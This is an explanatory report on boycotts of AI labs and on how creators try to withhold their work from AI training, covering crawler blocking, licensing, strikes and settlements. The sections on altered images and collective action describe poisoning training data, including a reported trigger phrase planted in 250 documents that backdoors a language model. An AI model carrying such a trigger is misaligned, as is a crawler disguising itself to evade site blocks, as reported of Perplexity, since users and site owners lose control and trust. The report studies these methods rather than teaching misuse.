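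Shoppers had become more sensitive to price and more willing to change brands, but this explains only part of the price cut. The researchers think the dairies also feared a wider boycott and the new price controls politicians were already calling for. This fear led the largest dairy to behave as if each tub cost 18% less to make. Brayden King, a management scholar, has likewise found that press attention and damage to a company's reputation can matter more than lost sales.

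French winemakers could not have changed their government's position on Iraq, whereas the dairies could meet boycotters' demands by cutting their prices. OpenAI is more like the dairies, at least when protesters object to one of its own contracts, because it can act on the complaint itself.

### Do chatbots meet the conditions?

Among these five cases, sales stayed down longest where buyers could easily switch to something similar and other people could see what they had chosen. Five cases are too few to show which of these two conditions matters more.

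| Product | Is there a close substitute? | Do others see people use it? | Did opponents buy more? | How long were sales down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French wine | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly | About six months, or not at all |
| Cottage cheese | Yes, white cheese, but organisers told people to avoid that too until it was cheaper | Rarely | No sign of it | About six weeks |
| Goya | For beans, but less so for seasoning | Rarely | Yes | Up to eight weeks, in Democratic counties only |
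| Bud Light | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | More than three years |
| Tesla | Yes | Yes | Possibly, in right-leaning parts of Germany | More than two years in the US, about one in Europe |
| ChatGPT | Yes, for most tasks | Rarely | Unknown | No clear fall |

ChatGPT users can switch to Claude or Gemini in an afternoon, much as Bud Light drinkers switched to Coors. But people who mostly drank Bud Light in company were more likely to give it up than those who drank it at home, and most chatbot use is unseen by others. Someone who posts a picture of a cancelled ChatGPT subscription can quietly renew it a month later.

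A single famous name helps a boycott because people know what to avoid. The French wine boycott covered 923 brands in the supermarket data, whereas "ChatGPT" is one name, as easy to remember as "Bud Light". But OpenAI also sells its models to businesses that build them into other products, and customers of those products may not know whose model they are using.

A buycott is probably less of a threat to a chatbot boycott than it was to the Goya boycott. Trump's supporters could buy extra beans, but OpenAI's admirers have little use for a second subscription. The loss of shelf space that hurt Bud Light also has no close equivalent for chatbots, except perhaps a lower app store ranking.

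### The case for boycotting one lab

Users can easily switch from one lab to another, so many may join a boycott of a single lab. That lab can win them back by changing. Its rivals can also gain customers by behaving better, and other labs saw an example of this when Claude's downloads surged after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

The main objection is that most of the money stays in the industry. Suppose that 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month leave OpenAI and 80,000 of them subscribe to a more careful rival at the same price. OpenAI loses $24 million a year and the rival gains $19.2 million, so the industry loses only $4.8 million. That would please someone who wants labs to compete on safety, but someone who thinks that every leading lab is doing something dangerous would see little improvement.

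A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude for fear that AI could kill everyone may still be paying a lab that is not safe enough. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people reliably does what they want.

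Andrea Bartz, in *Exactly how to resist generative AI*, rejects switching for a broader reason: "I think every AI company is bad." Bartz accepts that generative AI has some helpful uses but objects that the companies put profit above people's safety and welfare.

### The case for boycotting all generative AI

Marcus thinks large language models are unreliable, and he is concerned that companies are giving them more and more power to act. He worries less about human extinction than about catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. The strongest reason to boycott the whole industry is that all the leading labs use these models, so switching from one lab to another would do nothing about the danger.

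Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, is sceptical of the usual complaints about electricity, copyright and jobs because the details are more complicated than critics admit. ionathan.ch's *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), by an academic who refuses to use the tools, draws a simpler argument from Bowman, that the industry uses its power to cause harm, so people should not add to that power by using its products. On this view, it makes little difference which lab someone pays.

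Hendel and colleagues cite four conditions for a successful boycott from the scholar Daniel Diermeier: customers care passionately, they give up little by taking part, the issue is easy to understand, and the media cover it widely. A boycott of all generative AI does badly on the second condition because generative AI as a whole has no substitute. If a programmer saves five hours a month with Claude and values an hour at $60, quitting means losing $300 worth of time a month, while Anthropic loses $20. Israeli shoppers gave up much less, since they only had to eat something else for a few weeks.

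Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares many of the critics' fears but argues that people cannot boycott AI out of existence. Those who quit bear the whole burden, while everyone else keeps using it. In July 2026, 150 public figures called for a boycott of generative AI. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) replied that consumers have little effect on AI that businesses deploy. Businesses now supply more of OpenAI's revenue than consumers do, and most of Anthropic's. Clubic suggests that law and regulation might work better.

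Marcus calls a boycott a last resort because he has lost faith that the US government will act. He expects critics to say that China would carry on regardless, and he responds by proposing a deal with China. Consumers can't make that deal, though a large boycott might push politicians towards one. The cottage cheese case partly supports this approach, since the boycott covered every brand and the threat of regulation helped keep prices down.

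Marcus says people can lift the boycott if the leading labs "get their house in order", which is much vaguer than a price of 5 shekels. A single lab can't tell from this what would bring its customers back, or whether they would return if its rivals did nothing. Campaigners could give each lab a reason to act first by boycotting every lab but letting supporters return to any that met a published condition, such as allowing outside evaluators to test each new model before its release.

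### Would critics give up chatbots?

A June 2026 survey cited in TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that roughly one in four use them daily. Americans became more worried about AI over the same period. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company that sells people's data to AI developers, said that everyone who calls themselves anti-AI is using it.

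The survey doesn't support a claim that broad. About half of adults still don't use chatbots, and many of the strongest critics may be among them. The survey also didn't ask users whether they would give chatbots up. Even then, their answers might not predict their behavior, since many people who say they value privacy have never paid for it. Researchers could learn more by offering people money to go without chatbots for a month and checking whether they did.

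People who want to quit also can't avoid AI completely. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that it runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Marcus doesn't want people to boycott all of this, because he regards older systems such as route planners as safe. But when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above its results, users see it whether they want it or not.

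Employees who refuse to use the AI in their office software may not cost the vendor anything. Suppose an employer pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 staff, including an AI assistant, and 200 of them never use the assistant. The vendor still collects $30,000 a month and saves the cost of answering their requests. Those 200 people would have more effect if they persuaded the employer to buy a version without the assistant.

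### Does leaving cost influence?

Some people object that if the users who care most about safety leave, labs will hear only from those who care less. Hirschman had the same worry about declining firms in general. This objection is strongest for large customers. The banks and other companies that negotiated with Anthropic over data retention got new terms partly because it wanted to keep them as customers.

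The argument for staying a customer to keep influence is much weaker for someone who pays $20 a month. One subscriber among tens of millions has almost no influence to lose, and people who cancel can still write to politicians, join protests or explain their reasons in public. They may be more persuasive if nobody can accuse them of paying for what they condemn.

Experts may lose more by quitting, because their criticism is more useful when they know what the latest models can do. Some also leave the discussion altogether. In May 2026 Chad Whitacre, who had spent years seeking steady funding for open-source software, announced that he was withdrawing from technology and returning to a more "analog life". Willison, a fellow programmer, wrote that he would miss Whitacre's voice online.

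## Can creators keep their work out of AI training?

Writers, artists and publishers can put pressure on an AI lab by withholding their work only if they can keep the lab from getting it and the lab is worse off without it. Most of the available tools let some work through, and labs can usually replace ordinary web pages. Creators have more leverage when their material is scarce, specialised or new.

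### Asking crawlers to stay away

Labs gather text and pictures with crawlers, programs that move through the web and download pages. Since 1994, site owners have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. An owner names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it shouldn't fetch. The file is only a request, and a crawler's operator can ignore it.

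Many large sites began using the file against AI in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three popular collections of training text. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7% overall, and 20% to 33% for text from the largest and best-maintained sites. OpenAI was the main target. In one collection, sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text from the top sites, compared with 4.1% for sites that barred Meta's.

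Later counts suggest that opting out is common among big sites and rare elsewhere. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, found that 12.7% of top sites barred AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% barred all bots. But *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18 of 569 startups' websites barred a training crawler in October 2026. Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries that same month for *Who sets the consent signal?* and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic.

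Many of these owners never chose to opt out. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to default settings, almost all of them on one platform for online shops. On platforms that opt customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on. Campaigners might therefore protect more work by persuading one platform than by persuading thousands of site owners.

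Artists often lack both the knowledge and the means to opt out. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they knew what it did, but most did not trust AI companies to respect it.

### Which crawlers comply?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. For two weeks, they used the file to disallow most bots from every page. Bots are always allowed to read robots.txt itself, so the researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to that file, with 100% meaning full compliance.

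| Crawler | Operator | Purpose | Compliance with a full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetching pages for a user | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 3% |

These scores come from a single site and depend on which rule was tested. When the researchers opened one folder and barred the rest, GPTBot's compliance was only 31%. Some scores may also be too low because any program can use Applebot's name, and impostors may have broken the rules. When Liu and colleagues ran tests on their own sites, Applebot complied but Bytespider again did not.

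Compliance seems to have worsened since then. TollBit helps publishers charge AI bots, and its *State of the Bots* (2025) found that 3.3% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in late 2024 and 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, the share had reached 30%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

Much of this increase probably comes from bots that fetch a page to answer someone's question, not from training crawlers. Digiday reports that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while live fetches rose by about 33%. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's reasoning is that a person asked for the page. Anthropic says all its bots follow robots.txt. A page fetched for a user could still end up in a training set if the lab later trains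 on the conversation.

Publishers that opt out can also lose readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A site that earns $1 million a year from advertising would lose $70,000 a year if that income fell in proportion.

### Blocking crawlers on the network

Site owners can have a network company block crawlers rather than just ask them to stay away. Cloudflare relays traffic for more than 20% of web domains and can refuse a crawler before it reaches the page. In July 2026 it gave all customers separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from September 15 Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents by default on new customers' pages with ads.

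Google is harder to block because its main crawler, Googlebot, serves both its search engine and its AI products. Under the September rules, customers who block training also block Googlebot unless they choose otherwise. But *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Google supplies roughly 88% of sites' referral visitors, so few publishers can do without appearing in its results. Google offers a separate robots.txt setting that covers some AI uses, but site owners have to trust Google to apply it.

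Network blocking protects sites better than robots.txt does, but Liu and colleagues found that the blockers they tested missed some AI crawlers and could not stop training by Meta or Google. Blockers can also refuse only the crawlers they recognise. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its crawler. TollBit describes firms that rent out automated browsers that look like human visitors in a site's records and can pass tests meant to catch bots.

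### Charging for access

Some publishers would rather sell access than refuse it. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which began as a private trial in July 2025, a crawler that requests a page first receives a price. If its operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money. A year later, Cloudflare began experimenting with payment each time an answer uses a publisher's content, because the number of fetches is a poor measure of a page's value. Payment per use suits AI search better than training, since developers can rarely tell which training pages contributed to an answer.

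Publishers can also state their terms in a machine-readable licence. The simplest kind is a line in robots.txt that permits search and forbids training. Chowdhury proposes a fuller version in which a site lists a price for each purpose, and crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so that the site can check who sent them. In Chowdhury's example, training costs $0.002 per request. A newspaper with 500,000 articles would earn $1,000 from a complete crawl at that price. Chowdhury acknowledges that no such system can control what a company does with a page after obtaining it.

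### Paywalls and deletion

Newspapers and academic journals already use paywalls to keep their work from non-subscribers. A strict paywall sends the article only to readers who have logged in. A looser one sends the whole article and then hides it with a script in the reader's browser, so a crawler that doesn't run the script gets the full text. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many labs use, had collected paywalled articles this way. Even a strict paywall can't stop a subscriber from copying an article elsewhere or letting an AI agent read it through the subscriber's account.

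Deleting work from a site stops future crawlers but does not affect copies that labs or archives already hold. Common Crawl, whose archive goes back to 2008, applies a site's robots.txt only at the time of the crawl. Some developers apply later opt-outs to older copies. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers removed older pages from its training data if the site had since barred popular AI crawlers. But a model already trained on a page keeps what it learned unless its developer retrains it without that page.

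### Altered images

Artists who need to show their pictures in public can't easily put them behind a paywall. Millions of people have instead downloaded Glaze, a free University of Chicago program that changes an image in ways people barely notice but that affect what a model learns from it. A model trained on a treated charcoal portrait might associate the artist's name with a quite different style, so its imitations would be in the wrong style.

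Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to damage the model itself. It gives pictures of dogs, for example, features that a model associates with cats. If enough of these pictures enter the training data, the model starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In tests by its developers, Shan and colleagues, fewer than 100 treated images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image model of 2023, responded to one kind of request.

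Labs can undo much of this. In 2024 Hönig and colleagues found that simple steps, such as adding noise to an image and then enlarging it, defeated Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 another team built LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could remove them. Artists can treat new pictures with a better version of the software, but they can't update copies that a lab has already downloaded.

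### What losing data costs a lab

If creators did manage to withhold a lot of work, a scaling law could give a rough idea of the damage. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, who used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

**L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28**

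- **L** is the model's average error in predicting text.
- **N** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- **D** is the number of tokens it trains on.

The last part of the formula is the error from having limited data. If a lab loses a random 10% of its data, this part is multiplied by 1 / 0.9^0.28, an increase of about 3%. If it loses half, this part is multiplied by 2^0.28, an increase of about 21%. But for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three parts are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, so losing half the data would raise the total error by less than 2%. That percentage slightly understates the effect of losing the data, because the total includes the 1.69 that no model can remove.

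Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), working with the research group Epoch AI, refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper and got a larger exponent.

| | 2022 estimate | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for data | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla's error from limited data | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Rise in that error after losing 10% of data | 3% | 4% |
| Rise in that error after losing half | 21% | 29% |
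| Rise in total error after losing half | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Under the revised formula, the error from limited data grows faster as the dataset shrinks, but it starts out smaller, so a strike against a model like Chinchilla would do even less damage. Labs can also reuse their remaining data. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, so a lab that lost half its data could train on the other half twice with very little loss in performance.

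### Why the average misleads

The formula treats all text as interchangeable, as if creators were withholding a random sample of the web. Suppose 2,000 articles contain nearly everything written about a rare disease. Removing them from a collection of a billion documents would cut the data by 0.0002% and barely change the formula's result, but the model might no longer be able to answer a doctor's questions about the disease.

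*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out sites that had opted out did not lower a small model's average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers trained one model on a large web collection and another on the same collection without those sites, which made the collection 8% smaller. Both models saw the same number of tokens, so the experiment tested the loss of particular sites, not of volume. The first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%.

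In medicine, however, the score on a test of biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0% when Fan and colleagues put the sites that had opted out back into the later stages of training. The score on another specialised test, covering public health and science, rose by 2.4 points. These were small academic models, and the gap could be wider or narrower in a leading lab's model.

News publishers lost their leverage partly because other sites republish their stories. The filtering reduced the share of documents containing a long run of words from a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Publishers have more leverage over today's news, which no archive contains. TollBit found that bots fetched pages from national news sites almost five times as often to answer questions as for training. If a newspaper can block those fetches, it may affect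 a chatbot's answers the same day, whereas keeping articles out of training may have no visible effect for months.

Labs can also substitute synthetic data from their existing models, licensed material, and user conversations where their terms allow it. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users typed 500 words a week, OpenAI would receive 600 billion words a week, more than half as much text as Chinchilla trained on. Much of it would be repetitive or off limits, but it would include recent questions and corrections that the open web lacks.

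When creators withhold their work, they can also change the mix of material a model learns from. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). If labs respect these blocks and don't filter out the misinformation sites, their models could become less reliable.

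### Data strikes and collective action

In *Data Leverage* (2020), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and colleagues set out a theory of how the public can use data to influence technology companies. People can withhold data in a data strike, supply data that misleads a company's models, or give their data to a competitor. A strike works best against a system that needs a steady supply of new data, such as one that recommends films from recent ratings. Its effect on a model that has already been trained depends on whether the law makes the company delete the model or retrain it without the strikers' data.

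Helping a competitor may work better than striking, because the first data a company gets improves its models much more than later data does. Losing 20% of its data hardly hurts a large company, but a small rival that gains the same data may improve a great deal. In some simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), 20% of users could bring a small competitor 80% of the way to the large company's best performance by sharing their data with it.

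Small groups can have more influence by changing their data together. Hardt and colleagues (2023) called this algorithmic collective action and studied it in classifiers, models that sort items into categories. Suppose freelancers want a job site to label them as software engineers. They all add the same unusual punctuation mark to their résumés and, where they can, choose that label themselves. The site's classifier learns to connect the mark with the label, and later applies the label to anyone who uses the mark.

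Under the worst assumptions about competing labels, and with a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the formula for the group's success is

**success ≥ 1 − u × (1 − a) / a**

where a is the group's share of the data and u is the share of everyone else's records that already contain the mark. If the group supplies 1% of the data and the mark appears in one in 100,000 other records, the plan works at least 99.9% of the time. If the mark appears in one in 200, the guarantee falls to about 50%. In experiments on real résumés, groups that supplied less than 1% of the data could largely control the result.

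Large language models can also be vulnerable to small amounts of altered text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But this kind of sabotage is narrow, and it would give a lab good reason to filter its data more carefully. It could also hurt users who had no part in the dispute.

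Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group achieved its aim nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone, but only about 25% of the time when a second group was also changing its data. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real campaigns tend to split into separate groups. Each creator also has a reason to leave the strike to others. A publisher that joins may lose 7% of its traffic, while one that stays out keeps its readers and still benefits if the strike wins better terms for everyone.

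### The legal power to refuse

A 2019 European Union directive lets copyright holders forbid commercial data mining of work they publish online if they say so in a machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. Lawenda notes that it is still unsettled whether an opt-out counts when a platform set it by default.

American creators depend on the limits of fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies, with reservations, in decisions that do not bind other courts. Judge William Alsup held that fair use allowed Anthropic to train on books it had acquired lawfully but did not excuse the pirated copies it kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled the claim over those copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who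 sued had offered too little evidence that its models would hurt their sales, but he added that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal publisher. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, and its decision leaves open whether training chatbots on copyrighted work is fair use. The ruling binds federal trial courts in only three states and the Virgin Islands.

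Where training is fair use, creators can't forbid it and can only try to keep labs from getting copies. A news site can try to block crawlers, but a novelist whose book is on sale can't stop a lab from buying a copy and scanning it, as Anthropic did with millions of printed books.

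## What have creators won by refusing to supply or buy?

Creators who can't keep their work away from AI labs can still sue, boycott products made with AI, or refuse to work. Since 2023 the groups that could bargain as a single party have won money and some control over how companies use AI. Nearly all of them wanted pay, consent and credit, and very few asked for safer models.

### Strikes against studios and game companies

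The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, began a strike in May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined it in July. The two strikes shut down most of Hollywood for the summer, according to ABC7 News' *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of tentative deal made with studios*. Both unions were fighting over streaming pay as well as AI. SAG-AFTRA's video game performers struck in July 2024, mainly over AI, and returned to work in June 2025. Much of what the unions won concerns digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or body.

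| Strike | Length | Main terms on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers | 148 days | Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if material they receive is AI-generated |
| Film and television actors | 118 days | Studios need consent to make and use a performer's replica, and must pay for it |
| Video game performers | 320 days | Consent, pay and usage reports for replicas; performers can suspend consent during a strike |

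The writers also protected their fees. Under the terms listed in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, because the writer counts as the script's first author.

The actors' contract was worth more than $1 billion in new pay and benefits, according to SAG-AFTRA, but most of this was unrelated to AI. Game performers got an immediate 15.17% raise and three further raises of 3%, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). These raises add up to about 26% by November 2027. Performers earn at least 7.5 times the union's basic rate if a game uses a replica of their voice for a chatbot that answers players in real time, Comics Beat (2025) reported.

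Some actors thought the consent rules were too weak. Matthew Modine, a union board member who voted against the 2023 deal, argued that a performer who consented once could be giving a studio permission to recreate them forever, according to FOX 11's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies new contract with Hollywood studios*. An actor who needs the job may also find it hard to refuse consent.

The unions could bargain because studios needed thousands of their members at once and already had contracts with them. The unions also divided the employers. SAG-AFTRA said the makers of 80 games signed its AI terms while the big game companies held out. Those makers could then hire performers for these games whom the big companies couldn't. But the contract doesn't protect performers on non-union games such as the popular *Genshin Impact*, whose English-language cast had to continue its own refusal to work after the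 strike ended.

The strikes did very little to restrict AI labs. The writers' contract only reserves the right of their union, the WGA, to argue that training on scripts is forbidden. Studios generally own the scripts, so writers can't withhold them or sue over them. In December 2024 the union could only write to seven studio heads and ask them to stop the copying. Under the 2026 contract, studios must notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment for the writers, but the WGA's summary of the contract lists no duty to pay them.

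Both Hollywood unions reached their 2026 deals without striking. The writers' priority was their health fund, and their talks took less than a month, according to *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026). Producers told the actors they don't intend to put a wholly AI-generated performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". Union leaders expect this to keep such performers rare (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but a producer could probably find some added value in most cases.

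The actors' most useful gain in 2026 may be a ban on using replicas to replace strikers, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) describes. If a studio could finish a film with replicas, a strike would cost it much less, and the union would have little leverage to defend the other terms.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

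Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, which gave authors a strong legal claim even without a union contract. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and a federal judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

US law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so losing at trial could in theory have cost Anthropic from $362 million to $72 billion. Courts might well have reduced an award near the top of that range, but Anthropic took in roughly $5 billion in 2025 and had good reason to avoid a trial.

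The case was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. This let authors bargain together, much as union members do. An author with one pirated book could hardly have hired a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars, but the combined claims were large enough to support a case with $101.56 million in legal fees.

After fees and costs, the Anthropic settlement left about $1.38 billion for the 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 each, according to a calculation quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a publisher still holds the rights, it normally takes half. Many authors resented this split because their publishers hadn't written the books. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, expected about $21 million. Authors who had taken back their rights could keep the full amount, but books without a timely US copyright registration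 earned nothing.

The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Anthropic's share sale also brought forward the last $450 million owed to authors, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but this doesn't affect Claude if the company is right that none of its commercial models were trained on them. The settlement covers only past copying, and authors can still sue over Claude's output (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026).

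### Publishers who signed licences

News publishers have used lawsuits and the threat of blocking to win licensing deals. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI is the largest, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years (Everything-PR, *Publisher AI Licensing Deals*, 2026). That is about $50 million a year, or 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2026. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI in return for a commercial deal (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026). The New York Times is suing OpenAI but licenses its work to Amazon.

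AI licensing deals increasingly pay for access to current articles. Training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 such deals by September 2026 and is cited in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). This helps news publishers, because their bargaining power comes mostly from new stories.

Licensing revenue goes to the publisher, and journalists have no automatic right to a share. CJR reported in 2026 that the journalists' union at the New York Times had been bargaining for part of it.

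A licence signed by one publisher can weaken the bargaining position of the rest. Suppose full coverage of a country's news is worth $50 million a year to a lab, and five newspapers report most of the same events. If they bargained together, they could ask for up to $10 million each. But any one paper's coverage would be worth $40 million to the lab on its own, so the lab might pay $15 million to the first that signed, which is more than that paper could get by holding out with the group. The other four could then add only $10 million of value between them, or $2.5 million each.

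OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to a person interviewed by the Reuters Institute. A former chairman of a British publishers' association told Press Gazette that it "only takes one publisher to break away" to end a united position. IAC, which owned the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, tried to form a bargaining coalition. The effort failed because of conflicting business interests, CJR reported in 2024, and Dotdash Meredith signed with OpenAI.

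Publishers are trying again through a coalition called SPUR. More than 40 joined in October 2026, including the New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The coalition wants common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). These could stop labs from playing publishers off against each other over how they count uses or give credit, but would do less about price because of competition law.

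Lawsuits may still get all creators a better price. Court papers unsealed in September about OpenAI and paywalled articles could strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks, according to *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026).

### Contributors to Stack Overflow and Reddit

People who post on someone else's website have much less to bargain with. When Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their best answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts. Users had already given the site a permanent licence to whatever they posted, so they had no legal right to withdraw it.

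The site's volunteer moderators had done better in 2023, when they stopped work for about two months after the company told them to leave most suspected AI-written answers alone. The company agreed to new rules for removing such answers and to keep publishing its archive of posts. The site needed the moderators' continuing work and could not easily replace them, whereas it already had the answers on its servers.

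Reddit's users lost a bigger fight in June 2023, when more than 8,000 of its forums went private to protest against new charges for access to its data. The charges threatened popular apps for reading the site. Reddit said it had introduced the charges partly because AI developers were using the data for free. It made some exceptions, such as for accessibility apps, but kept the charges and pressed moderators to reopen the forums. By early 2024 Reddit had data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years, and the people who wrote the posts received none of it. Its daily users in the last quarter of 2023 were up 27% on a year earlier.

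A much larger withdrawal from Stack Overflow had no organiser. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that activity on the site fell about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. People had begun to ask ChatGPT instead. This could eventually deprive labs of useful training data, but it gives contributors no bargaining power, because nobody can offer to reverse it.

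### Boycotts of products made with AI

The backlash against Duolingo, the language-learning app, is one of the few with usable figures. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said the company would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users said they were quitting. Daily users still grew 40% over the year to the second quarter, to 47.7 million. That was the bottom of the company's forecast of 40% to 45%, and von Ahn partly blamed the backlash. At 45% growth Duolingo would have had about 49.4 million daily users, so the backlash may have reduced its daily users by up to 1.7 million. Revenue rose 41%. Von Ahn softened the message, but the company kept expanding its use of AI.

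Players have punished small games more than successful ones. In December 2025 the publisher of *Postal: Bullet Paradise* cancelled the game within days of announcing it, after players accused the developer of using AI art. But *ARC Raiders*, which critics attacked for using AI-generated voices, sold more than 12 million copies in about three months. In music, The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025 while the press was exposing the band as AI-generated.

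Illustrators have had more success with companies whose customers care about art. In January 2024, Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, denied that a promotional picture contained AI-generated parts. It then admitted the picture did, and promised to work harder to keep AI out of its marketing. The company depended on both its artists and its players, who were complaining together.

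Leaving a big platform has achieved less. In June 2024, artists angry that Meta was training AI on Instagram posts moved to Cara, a site that bans AI-generated images. Cara grew from 40,000 users to 650,000 in about a week, but it still had only about one user for every 3,000 on Instagram, and Meta continued the training. Artists who leave a big platform also give up the audience they had there.

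### Did any of them seek safer AI?

None of these strikes, licences or settlements is known to have set conditions on how a lab tests its models or how fast it releases them. This is partly because neither American labour law nor copyright law gives creators a way to demand a test for loss of control. Labour law makes employers negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions, and a court in a copyright case can award money or order a company to destroy copies. Andrea Bartz, one of the three authors who sued Anthropic, objects to every AI company, but the lawsuit could only be about copying.

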